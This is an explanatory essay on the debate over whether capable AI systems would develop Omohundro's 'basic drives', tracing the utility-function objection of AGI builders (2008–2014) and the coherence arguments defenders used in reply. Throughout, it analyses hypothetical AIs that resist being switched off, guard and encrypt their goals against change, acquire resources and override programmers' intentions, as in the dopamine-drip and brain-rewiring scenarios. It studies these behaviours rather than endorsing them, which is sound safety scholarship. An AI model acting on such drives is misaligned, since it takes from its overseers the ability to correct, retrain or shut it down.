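# The utility-function objection to AI risk arguments: its first form (2008–2014) and its return after 2018

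## Utility functions, coherence and the argument for basic AI drives

The utility-function objection is a criticism of arguments that a sufficiently capable AI system would tend to protect itself and gather resources, whether or not anyone designed it to. These arguments are based on the idea from economics of an agent that maximizes expected utility. Between 2008 and 2014, builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's) objected that the systems they were designing had no utility function. From 2018, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, objected instead that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so it is unclear what expected utility theory predicts.

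The first objection was a response to an argument that Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, published in 2007 and 2008. The second was mainly a response to a later argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both arguments relied on a small amount of decision theory.

### Utility functions and lotteries

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For an agent that likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, the numbers could be 10, 6 and 0. If the agent knows what it will get from each choice, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 would lead to the same choices. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too.

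Decision theorists call an uncertain prospect a lottery: a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an option's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent can choose between a banana for certain and a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and a cherry on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the banana has a utility of 6, so an expected utility maximizer takes the banana. If the chance of the apple rises to 70 percent, the lottery's expected utility is 7 and the agent prefers it. The banana's utility of 6 means only that the agent is indifferent between the banana and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of an apple and a 40 percent chance of a cherry.

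In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked in the opposite direction. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked when such numbers exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one or it finds them equally good.
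- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a cherry to a coin flip between a banana and a cherry.

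If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω, and *L*(ω) is the probability of ω under *L*. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Doubling the fruit numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 15 and 3, and the even coin flip (now worth 13) still loses to the banana (15).

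This is a representation theorem. It shows that a utility function can describe any preferences that obey the axioms. It does not specify how the agent arrives at its choices or imply that breaking the axioms leaves the agent worse off. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the theorem does not refer to exploitation or dominated strategies. Predicting that capable agents will obey the axioms requires a further argument.

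### What inconsistency costs

The usual further argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay one cent to exchange a fruit for one it likes better. If it starts with an apple, it will give a trader the apple and one cent for a cherry, then the cherry and one cent for a banana, and finally the banana and one cent for the original apple. It now has the same apple and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost the agent three dollars.

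The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Refusing every trade would have left it with the same apple and more money. Any consistent ranking of the three fruits would have prevented the loss. The argument assumes that the agent takes each offer as it comes, since an agent that foresees the third trade may turn down the first. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight blocks the standard version and offers other versions meant to work against agents that use it.

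Circular preferences violate only transitivity. Yudkowsky's example of violating independence, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), is an experiment called the Allais paradox. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50 percent chance of $1 million or a 45 percent chance of $5 million, most people take the chance of $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

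Yudkowsky gives an example in which the inconsistency loses the person money. If a coin lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get the gamble selected by a switch, where A is a certain $1 million and B is a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, the person faces the second pair of gambles and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they face the first pair and pay another cent to move it back. They have wasted one cent on heads and two on tails, so they would have done better in either case by leaving the switch alone.

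Coherence arguments of this kind hold that an agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility will do worse by its own preferences, and that capable agents will therefore fit that description. Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and refers readers who want the mathematics to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics. The completeness axiom is harder to defend in this way, because an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked without having circular preferences.

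### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to AI systems that can rewrite themselves. A shorter, less mathematical version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. He argued that without very careful design, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

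Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation at the conference, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". He included such systems whether they were built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. So "any design" covers every internal construction, provided the system has goals and acts on them. A program without goals in this sense is therefore not a counterexample to his claim. He also assumed that a system of any sophistication could foresee at least some consequences of its actions.

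The argument then turns to self-modification. Such a system can change its own software and hardware. A change that makes it learn faster improves its results for the rest of its existence, while one that accidentally alters its goals worsens them for just as long, judged by its current goals. The system therefore has reason to improve itself, and to study itself closely before doing so. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this. If they locked the system out of its own code, the lock would be another obstacle to its goal. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it could build a second machine to do the improved computation instead.

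If designers leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, however, later modifications are unlikely to preserve them. Omohundro concluded that a system that expects to keep changing would therefore have reason to work out what its goals are and write them down. A reader of his paper opened the discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* by asking why a program whose decisions merely look purposeful to observers would have any reason to stabilize its goals.

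Written-down goals can conflict. If the chess robot's owner also wants it to play checkers, it has to decide how much time to spend learning each game. Omohundro presented a utility function as one way to settle such conflicts. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and when results are uncertain, the system weights each number by the outcome's probability. He then appealed to the expected utility theorem of economics. In his version, a system can always represent its preferences as the expectation of a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities", meaning ways to lose resources without any benefit by its own standards.

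Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, deliberately departed from von Neumann's approach by talking about vulnerabilities. He conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI system which developed in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms, but he thought it much easier to argue that violating them leads to losses. His example was a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who wastes time and fuel driving in a circle. This loss occurs even without a trader to exploit the circular preferences.

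In the same talk he described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then returned every day for a month. Evolution would remove such a flaw only if birds met shiny bumpers often enough for it to affect their survival. A self-improving system, on Omohundro's account, would look for its vulnerabilities in advance, including ones it had never encountered. This is why he expected classical economic theory to describe AI systems better than it describes people. He did not expect a perfect fit, because calculating the best action usually takes too much computation. A real system would approximate it, using its computing power where it mattered most.

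Omohundro argued that a system with an explicit utility function has strong reason to protect it. He imagined a book-loving agent whose utility function an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. This is a terrible outcome under the original function, because the agent will spend its future destroying what it used to collect. To prevent such changes, a system might keep copies of the function in several places, use error correction against accidental damage and encrypt it against tampering. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to this drive for protection. A utility function might refer to its own stored form. It might take up so much storage that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. Or a system might add a desire for revenge and show this to an opponent to make its threats believable.

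Self-protection and resource acquisition are the last steps in the argument, and both follow quickly. A chess-playing robot wins no more games once it is switched off, so outcomes in which it is off score very low. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Omohundro's 2007 paper lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity (the search for new ways to raise utility). In his view, a system with an explicit goal that contradicts a drive need not follow the drive, though it is at some disadvantage if it doesn't.

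How useful extra resources are to an agent depends on its utility function. In the summit talk, the chess program's utility is the total number of games it wins, which has no upper limit, so more resources are always useful. A program whose utility depended only on winning its current game would have much less reason to look for energy elsewhere. Omohundro considered goals with built-in limits on resource use but thought that the pressure to acquire more would remain. The expected utility theorem does not settle this, because it places no restriction on which outcomes an agent values.

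### Yudkowsky's coherence argument

Yudkowsky's version makes fewer assumptions about the machine. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* credits Omohundro with the original version of its main example. A traveler pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, spending $150 to end up where they started.

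The argument starts with the claim, already illustrated, that violations of coherence correspond to visibly wasteful behavior. Yudkowsky adds that strong and general optimization tends to remove such waste, largely regardless of where the optimization comes from. Programmers who saw their system paying for circular taxi rides would correct it. A training process that rewards good results would reinforce a policy of avoiding such rides, and the system might detect the loss itself. None of these corrections requires decision theory, since the loss is a problem in its own right.

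In the last part of the argument, Yudkowsky claimed that a highly optimized agent will look coherent to people, so we should reason about it as though it maximized expected utility. He argued that if a mistake is simple enough for people to predict, and serious enough to be worth noticing, the agent can find and remove it too. Its remaining mistakes will be ones people cannot foresee. He did not claim that the agent will be perfectly coherent, which would take more computation than any real agent has.

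This conclusion is modest, and Yudkowsky listed ways it could fail. Some inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so neither it nor anyone else would have reason to remove them. Engineers might produce a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that nobody has discovered. He advised against any plan for safe AI that depends on advanced agents becoming coherent.

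Later writers have tended to treat the two arguments as one. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, draws on both Omohundro and Yudkowsky for a simple argument that AGI systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility, because otherwise someone could offer them trades that lead to a guaranteed loss. The reasoning was still in use in September 2026, when Levine offered coherence theorems to mathematicians new to AI safety as one reason to expect agents to maximize utility. He suggests that competition may select for agents that fit the model "even if they were not designed that way", but he calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

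### Explicit and as-if utility functions

The term "utility function" has two meanings in these arguments. An explicit utility function is written into a system, which uses it to make choices. An as-if utility function describes a system's choices, whether or not anything in the system represents that function.

Yudkowsky gives a good example of the second kind. A hospital administrator named Robert wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices are equally consistent with pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may find pricing a life repugnant and may never have thought of a figure. He may have adjusted his spending until he could see no way to save more lives.

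Yudkowsky's coherence argument yields only an as-if utility function, while Omohundro's argument involves both as-if and stored utility functions. Omohundro's appeal to the expected utility theorem shows at most that a system without vulnerabilities behaves as if it had a utility function. His claim that the system will also store one and defend it rests on his separate argument about self-modification. A system can copy its utility function to a safe place, or encrypt it, only if it has one stored. His case for self-protection and resource acquisition doesn't require a stored utility function, since a robot that merely behaves as if it valued future chess victories would also have reason to stay switched on.

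The two kinds also require different evidence. An engineer can inspect a system's design and find no explicit utility function, but that does not refute an as-if description, which concerns only behavior. As-if descriptions are also very easy to construct. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) points out that the traveler who spends $150 on taxis may assign more utility to histories that include a round trip.

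## The objection of AGI builders, 2008–2014: real designs have no utility function

A few researchers who were trying to build AGI compared their own designs with the agent in Omohundro's argument and found little resemblance. The most outspoken was Richard Loosemore of Wells College. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang raised related objections. Goertzel's main project was an AGI design called OpenCog, and Wang, of Temple University, was developing a reasoning system called NARS. Alexander Kruel, who regularly took part in online debates about AI risk, questioned whether the drives Omohundro described were basic.

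People on both sides often treated three claims as one: that an AGI will contain no explicit utility function, that its goals will be vague or will shift, and that a capable system would notice and correct a badly specified goal. Any one of these could be true of a system without the others, and they weaken Omohundro's argument to different degrees.

### Goal stacks and weak constraints

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), written for a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave the fullest account of the alternative to utility functions. Its title refers to a scenario from a 2012 New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, in which a computer tasked with maximizing human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thought this scenario and Omohundro's warnings both assumed one particular kind of AI.

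Loosemore called it Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world, and combines them into statements with a degree of truth. A separate motivation system holds the goals as statements of the same kind and breaks each goal into subgoals. Loosemore later called this a goal stack, because the system works on the newest subgoal and then returns to the one beneath it. The system applies an explicit utility function to states of the world and searches for the plan with the highest expected utility.

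Loosemore's alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many small elements that need not stand for anything a person could name. The elements are connected by weak constraints, meaning ones the system can violate when enough other constraints favor doing so. Each element keeps adjusting its state to fit its constraints, and the system's decision is the pattern in which the elements settle. Loosemore expected motivation to work by the same mechanism as thought, so a lot of context would affect what the system tried to do. The design is close to connectionism, the approach to AI and psychology that models thinking with neural networks. He allowed that such a system might compute utilities somewhere, but thought they would not play a pivotal role.

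### How each design would choose

Suppose people ask each system to make them happy, and it compares building parks with putting everyone on a dopamine drip. The numbers below are invented.

The goal-stack system scores outcomes by average happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is now 6, and parks would raise it to 7. The drip has a 90 percent chance of raising it to 10 and a 10 percent chance of being successfully resisted, which would leave it at 5. The drip's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so the system chooses the drip and adds subgoals such as obtaining dopamine. If resistance is twice as likely to succeed, the expected utility falls only to 9. The system counts people's objections only as a risk of failure, and it may add a subgoal of overcoming them.

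In the weak-constraint system, each plan has an element that switches on if support for the plan outweighs opposition. The drip gets 4 points for the pleasure it would cause, but loses 2 because people object, 2 because doctors consider it harmful, 2 because the programmers say they meant something else, and 1 because people would stop seeing their friends. The total is −3, so its element stays off. Parks get 2 points for pleasure, 1 because people have asked for them and 1 because friends could meet there, and lose 1 for their cost. The total is +3, so their element switches on and activates others for steps such as finding land. In a full network, influence would run in both directions and the elements would keep adjusting until they settled.

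This system chooses parks without scoring states of the world. As a simple network of this kind settles, it increases the combined weight of the constraints it satisfies, but that number measures patterns inside the network.

Loosemore meant his design to avoid a single point of failure. In the example, removing any one of the four objections would still leave the drip off, but removing two of the larger ones would raise its total to +1 and switch the drip on. Spreading motivation over many constraints therefore protects against one mistake, though not several. A programmer could have written the same objections into the goal-stack system's utility function as penalties, and that system would then have chosen parks too. But the programmer would have had to think of them in advance, while Loosemore expected his system to draw on whatever it had learned.

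### What AI builders said they used

Loosemore counted the roughly seven billion human beings as AGIs of the weak-constraint type, and found no existing AGIs of the logical type. In a longer version of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, posted in 2015 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, he conceded that nobody had built a complete weak-constraint AGI either. If he was right about how brains work, people show that general intelligence can exist without an explicit utility function. But they are poor evidence against basic drives, since most people try to stay alive and many accumulate far more than they need.

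In the discussion of the forum version, Loosemore reported that the AI builders he had talked to, including all those who came to the symposium, would never consider using a utility function and goal stack in a real system. He had rejected the approach himself in the mid-1980s. He said he knew of only four other people working on complete AGI designs, and that three of them (Goertzel, Peter Voss and Monica Anderson) accepted the logic of his paper.

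When a reader asked what these builders used instead, Loosemore answered that most people built planning engines with several goals and added improvised code to check the plans. He also said that most of the people he knew had not yet reached the stage where they needed to think about a motivation system. His report is therefore reasonable evidence that the builders in his circle disliked explicit utility functions, but weak evidence about what a finished AGI would contain.

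Goertzel gave a theoretical reason to doubt that an AGI would use the methods of decision theory. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published dialogues with Goertzel and Wang on LessWrong in 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), conducted between January and March, Muehlhauser wanted to build AI from computable approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning and decision theory. Goertzel replied that the mathematical arguments for this ideal make assumptions that no real system meets. One such argument was the Dutch book argument, a relative of the money pump, in which a person with inconsistent probabilities accepts a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Another assumes that every route to a conclusion produces the same estimate of its truth, which in practice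 would take unlimited computing power.

Muehlhauser answered that limited reasoners can still approximate the ideal. Goertzel pointed out that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with very limited resources, so nobody had proved that approximating the ideal was best. This is a fair criticism of Omohundro too, since the theorem he relied on does not show that real systems will approximate expected utility maximization.

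Goertzel did not oppose giving AI systems goals. He used a definition of intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" to guide his own work. He suggested giving an AGI goals that looked benevolent and a roughly human-like design, but making it more inclined than humans to choose its actions rationally from its goals. He had also outlined a self-modifying system called GOLEM that might keep its initial goals as it rewrote itself, although he didn't know whether anyone could ever build it.

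Omohundro's argument does not require a system to have an explicit utility function to start with, because he expected systems with implicit goals to work them out and write them down. To counter this, a builder must explain why a system would leave its goals implicit. Goertzel suggested that pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than many other kinds of intelligent processing, so a highly intelligent system may have to rely partly on processes that it never spells out. Such a system might have no complete utility function to copy or encrypt, but it could still protect itself and gather resources. Omohundro's defenders replied that it could act as if it had a utility function.

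### Goals that change with experience

Goertzel also expected a system with partly implicit goals to drift away from some of them. His example was an AI whose goal was to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He had a strong intuition that a highly intelligent system would abandon this goal as it interacted with the world, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

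Wang had a detailed account of how goals could change. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists descriptions of his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) going back to 1993. He designed it on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing resources. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which he was citing by April 2012, explains that people give NARS some original goals and it derives others from its beliefs. If A is a goal and NARS has a belief that B leads to A, that is a reason for B to become a goal too.

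Before NARS pursues B, it adjusts B's desire-value, a number that reflects how desirable B is according to all the goals the system has considered. Only events with high desire-values become goals that it acts on. For example, if people ask NARS to make them happy and it believes that gifts make people happy, it raises the desire-value of giving gifts. A goal of saving money lowers that value. If the result is high enough, NARS starts giving gifts.

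The system does not permanently record that it adopted gift-giving to make people happy, because keeping track of every such connection would take too many resources. It may therefore keep giving gifts after they stop making anyone happy. Wang called this goal alienation and considered it inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He thought art and recreational games had developed the same way, from activities that originally served some other purpose.

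Wang's undated course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, list "no given probability and utility functions" as one difference between NARS and traditional decision theory. When goals conflict, NARS chooses the one with the higher numerical desire-value. But these numbers cover only what the system has considered so far, and they change with experience, so they are not a fixed ranking of all possible outcomes. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, a paper for the 2015 AGI conference, Wang and Hammer argued that decision theory and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) are unsuitable for AGI because they assume more knowledge and resources than an AGI will have.

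Muehlhauser and Wang discussed the consequences for safety in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012). Wang argued that designers cannot make an AGI safe by choosing its initial goals, because its experience will help determine which goals it pursues. He thought its education would matter more, as it does for a child, though even a good education could not guarantee safety. Muehlhauser agreed that a system's instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to other goals, would change as it learned. But he expected it to protect its final goals, for much the same reason Omohundro had given.

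This reply assumes that the system keeps its final goals separate from its other goals and uses them to judge possible changes to itself. NARS, as Wang described it, processes a derived goal independently of the goal it came from, and a derived goal can become dominant. The system also can't reliably predict how a change will affect its future behavior. If AGIs resemble NARS in these respects, Omohundro's argument that they will guard their original goals is much weaker.

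The argument that an AGI would protect itself and acquire resources holds up better. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a paper for the December 2012 AGI conference in Oxford, Wang (2012) agreed with Omohundro that an AGI would very likely develop both goals. He denied that it would pursue them whatever the consequences, because it would have other goals to consider. He noted that everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued without regard for anything else. His solution for both people and machines was to keep such goals from becoming dominant. He also advised against designing an AGI within frameworks that assume a single goal, among which he included reinforcement learning.

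Wang, one of the main builders of a system without a given utility function, still expected two of the basic drives. He disagreed with Omohundro about how strong they would be. His own account leaves their strength uncertain, since he wrote that an AGI cannot consider all of its goals in every decision. A goal of acquiring resources might therefore escape the influence of the goals that would normally restrain it, or persist after it had stopped serving any of them.

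### Drives as a design choice

Kruel objected to a different step in a 2011 LessWrong post. He accepted for the sake of argument that greater intelligence would help with almost any goal, but doubted that an AI would make full use of its intelligence, or try to increase it, unless someone gave it an incentive. He thought a human infant without innate drives, such as those to find food, avoid pain and gain status, would grow up with no wish to become rich or rule a country, even though it had the same potential for intelligence as other people.

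Kruel also imagined telling an AI to reach Africa without telling it how. It might wait for continental drift to take it there. People would call this stupid, but the AI has unlimited patience unless its designers give it a preference for speed. Kruel argued that designers must specify that the system should maximize expected utility, reach its goals quickly or efficiently, and improve itself. In the discussion he added that they must define what counts as its destruction and make it care about avoiding this. Singularity Institute researchers argued that an AI would not be friendly to humans unless its designers made it so. Kruel asked why a behavior as complicated as unlimited self-improvement should appear without similar effort.

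One reader answered with a calculation, which assumed that being in Africa is worth 100 units of utility and that the AI has a 0.00001 percent chance of being destroyed each year. Waiting a year would then lower its expected utility by 0.00001 units, and even that tiny difference would make an expected utility maximizer choose to leave now. Kruel agreed that a full expected utility maximizer with sufficiently detailed goals would have drives of this kind. But he thought it was misleading to call them basic, because they belonged to one sophisticated design that nobody was likely to create by accident.

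Omohundro was discussing only systems that have goals and act on them, so the infant example does not count against him. The Africa example is more relevant, because the AI has a goal but no standard for choosing between ways of reaching it. As another reader observed, people who build an AI to solve problems will usually care how long it takes. Kruel replied that most machines work within limits on time, space and resources. Such limits could weaken the drives considerably.

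In his blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (29 October 2010), Goertzel had also rejected general predictions about AGI. He disputed the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably wipe out humanity. In the 2012 dialogue he complained that Singularity Institute researchers defended this claim by imagining a mind chosen at random from all possible minds, although nobody was proposing to build one that way. He thought Omohundro's drives would appear only if many separate AIs competed for resources.

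Muehlhauser and Goertzel continued the argument in April and May 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. They discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the drives argument, in which many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Goertzel accepted that such means exist, but he thought the conclusion followed only for agents produced by something like natural selection, not for carefully engineered ones. Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems would find these means themselves when planning how to achieve their goals. Muehlhauser had the better argument on this point, since the chess robot's reason to stay switched on does not depend on having competitors.

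More fundamentally, Goertzel doubted that a superhuman AGI could usefully be described as optimizing anything. A dog might think of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but misses most of what humans do. This is a reason to be cautious about all predictions of superhuman behavior, including hopeful ones. Goertzel acknowledged that his arguments also did not fully support his own confidence that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

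### Correcting a badly specified goal

Loosemore made the most ambitious claim in this debate, that even a goal-stack AI would not carry out the dopamine plan. He imagined its programmers telling it that the plan resulted from a design error. The AI would go ahead only if it replied that it didn't care. Loosemore said that such an AI would be following a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that it could not consider that its reasoning might be wrong once it had reached a conclusion.

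A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning was fallible. Its abstract concepts would have unclear boundaries, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut some searches short. Loosemore thought the system could not combine this knowledge with a rule to act as though it were infallible. In the forum version, he added that a system which ignored such a large inconsistency would probably have ignored others as it developed, and so would never have become superintelligent. He predicted that a goal-stack AI would recognize the problem, redesign itself as a weak-constraint system, and keep the code that checked its plans against its programmers' intentions in a secure place.

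Loosemore quoted a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky had considered checking code, which would make an AI consult its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky warned that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might achieve this most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them. He thought Yudkowsky was assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction. In Loosemore's view, designers could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

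An AI that knows it is fallible has a reason to check its factual beliefs, such as whether the drip causes pleasure. But the goal-stack system in the example above may be entirely right about the drip's effects. Its plan is a mistake only by the standard of what people meant. It could understand what they meant and still score outcomes by average happiness, in which case their protest would give it no reason to stop. Loosemore's argument works for a system that already gives weight to its programmers' intentions, or whose goals can change in response to everything it learns, but it does not show that every intelligent system will be like this.

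Loosemore concluded that Omohundro's analysis was moot, because only a system that believed itself infallible would pursue its goals so single-mindedly. But a system can have the drives Omohundro described without a misspecified goal or excessive confidence. A chess robot that doubts its own reasoning still can't win games if it is switched off, and more computing power would help it check its conclusions.

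Loosemore's prediction resembles Omohundro's account of self-improvement. In both, the AI finds a weakness in its design, rewrites itself to fix it, and protects code it considers important. In Loosemore's version, the protected code makes the AI consult its programmers, so whether it would accept being switched off depends on how much weight that code gives to their answer.

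## The defenders' answer, 2008–2014: an AI can act as if it had one

Omohundro's defenders answered that a system without an explicit utility function could still behave like a utility maximizer, and that its behavior was what mattered. They made this case mostly in LessWrong comment exchanges with Kruel and other skeptics. They seldom argued that AGI builders would write utility functions into their designs.

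### Seeing why consistency pays

The simplest version came up in 2013, in the discussion of *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post Kaj Sotala co-wrote. SI was the Singularity Institute, which planned to develop a complete theory of safe AI and then build an AGI from it before anyone else built one. The post contrasts utility-maximizing designs with OpenCog and similar systems, which are big and messy and have several human-like drives. One defender of Omohundro commented that he had only ever assumed an AGI could understand the economic argument for acting as if it had a utility function, not that it would have one.

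This is an accurate reading of Omohundro. The idea that an agent need not contain its utility function was older than his work. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) treats the function as external to the agent, part of the problem the designer wants to solve, and notes that some designs may represent it explicitly but need not. However, that paper uses the function as a standard for judging agents, which applies to bad agents as well as good ones. Omohundro also needed a reason to expect agents to score well.

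Suppose a delivery robot runs on hundreds of rules and has no utility function. Three of the rules make it exchange battery A for battery B, B for C, and C for A whenever it can, and each exchange takes a minute. If the robot can inspect its own rules, it may notice that three exchanges take three minutes and leave it with the battery it started with, and then reverse one of the rules. Its choices would then fit a consistent ranking of the batteries, even though it stores no number for any of them.

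This repair works only if the robot treats three lost minutes as a loss, and the economic argument does not show that it will. If its rules give no weight to time, it can understand every step of the argument and go on exchanging batteries, much as a person can understand the argument about the Allais gambles and keep the same preferences.

The argument also doesn't determine which rule the robot should change. Reversing the first makes A its favorite battery, reversing the second makes B its favorite, and reversing the third makes C its favorite. Any of these changes would stop the waste. A messy system could therefore become more consistent by correcting itself and still end up with goals that nobody, including its builders, could have predicted.

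### Heuristic soup

A second reader of the 2013 post called the defender's comment an excellent point, but thought Omohundro was still assuming too much about goals. In his 2007 paper, Omohundro imagined a chess program that receives the rules and its goal in formal logic. It learns by simulating games and looking for regularities in them, and later redesigns how it represents positions. The reader doubted that this program would have the goal of winning at chess in the ordinary sense, because after a slight change of context it might go on solving some mathematically similar problem without detecting any difference.

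The reader also questioned the utility function in Omohundro's example, the total number of games won. Programmers would more likely make the program maximize its percentage of wins, given the number of games it expects to play and the resources it has. By that measure, winning 9 games out of 10 is as good as winning 900 out of 1,000, so the program gains nothing by arranging to play more. It would gain nothing from receiving more computing power either.

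The reader then offered the defenders an easier case, a system that trades on the stock market and whose programmers try to give it a robust concept of maximizing a company's profits. The reader asked whether the programmers would succeed if the system was a "heuristic soup", a mixture of many rules of thumb, but did not answer the question.

Such a system could fail in two ways. It might learn to raise the balance shown in the company's accounts by any means available, in all sorts of circumstances. This goal would be wrong but robust, and it would give the system a reason to stay switched on. Alternatively, the system's rules might work well in ordinary markets but produce aimless behavior elsewhere. Only the second failure undermines Omohundro's argument.

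A defender replied that a system without strongly goal-directed behavior would be at best an early prototype, not an AGI. Even a system that only answers questions needs the goal of answering them accurately. The defender admitted that nobody knew whether heuristic soup was a practical way to build a goal-directed AGI. It is possible, since humans are heuristic soups themselves, but it might be extremely difficult. A more mathematical design might be easier, or it might be impossible.

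This answer keeps Omohundro's conclusion but applies it to fewer systems. Defenders had done something similar in the 2011 discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* A critic there pointed out that real chess programs already played better than any human and had a simple goal, yet showed none of the behavior Omohundro described. The critic thought infinite computing power would not change this. One defender answered that such programs cannot represent anything beyond the board. The defender said that by "sufficiently powerful" Omohundro should have meant generally intelligent, and that the opening of his paper had handled this point badly.

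That is a reasonable correction, since a program with no representation of its off switch cannot plan to protect it. But it makes Omohundro's claim less striking, because more computing power would not be enough to produce the drives. The system would also need a broad model of the world and a goal that survives changes of circumstance, and whether it has these depends on its design.

### Goals as outcomes

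Another defender, arguing with Kruel on LessWrong in 2013, tried to avoid the question of what is inside the machine. Kruel thought it would be very hard to make an AI pursue any definite goal, and that a vague or incoherent goal might leave it unable to work at all. The defender replied that goals are just the outcomes a system tends to produce, so they can't be vague or contradictory in the way a programmer's description of them can.

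A second participant suggested the incoherent goal of painting everything red and also painting everything blue. The defender said this was not a goal, because nothing could bring it about. The participant answered that, in that case, volcanoes and protons have goals too.

The defender accepted this. People could describe an earthquake as having preferences, but the physical explanation is just as simple and more informative. Such a description becomes useful when people can predict a system's results but not the steps it will take. A spectator who can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move can still be confident that he will beat an ordinary player. Attributing a desire to a coin that always lands heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" already covers everything it does.

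The second participant then described two machines that paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that people see everything as blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. The first was apparently trying to make things look blue to people and the second was just painting, but they had produced exactly the same outcomes until the button appeared. The participant concluded that a goal is an internal state of a system, and that outcomes are only evidence of it.

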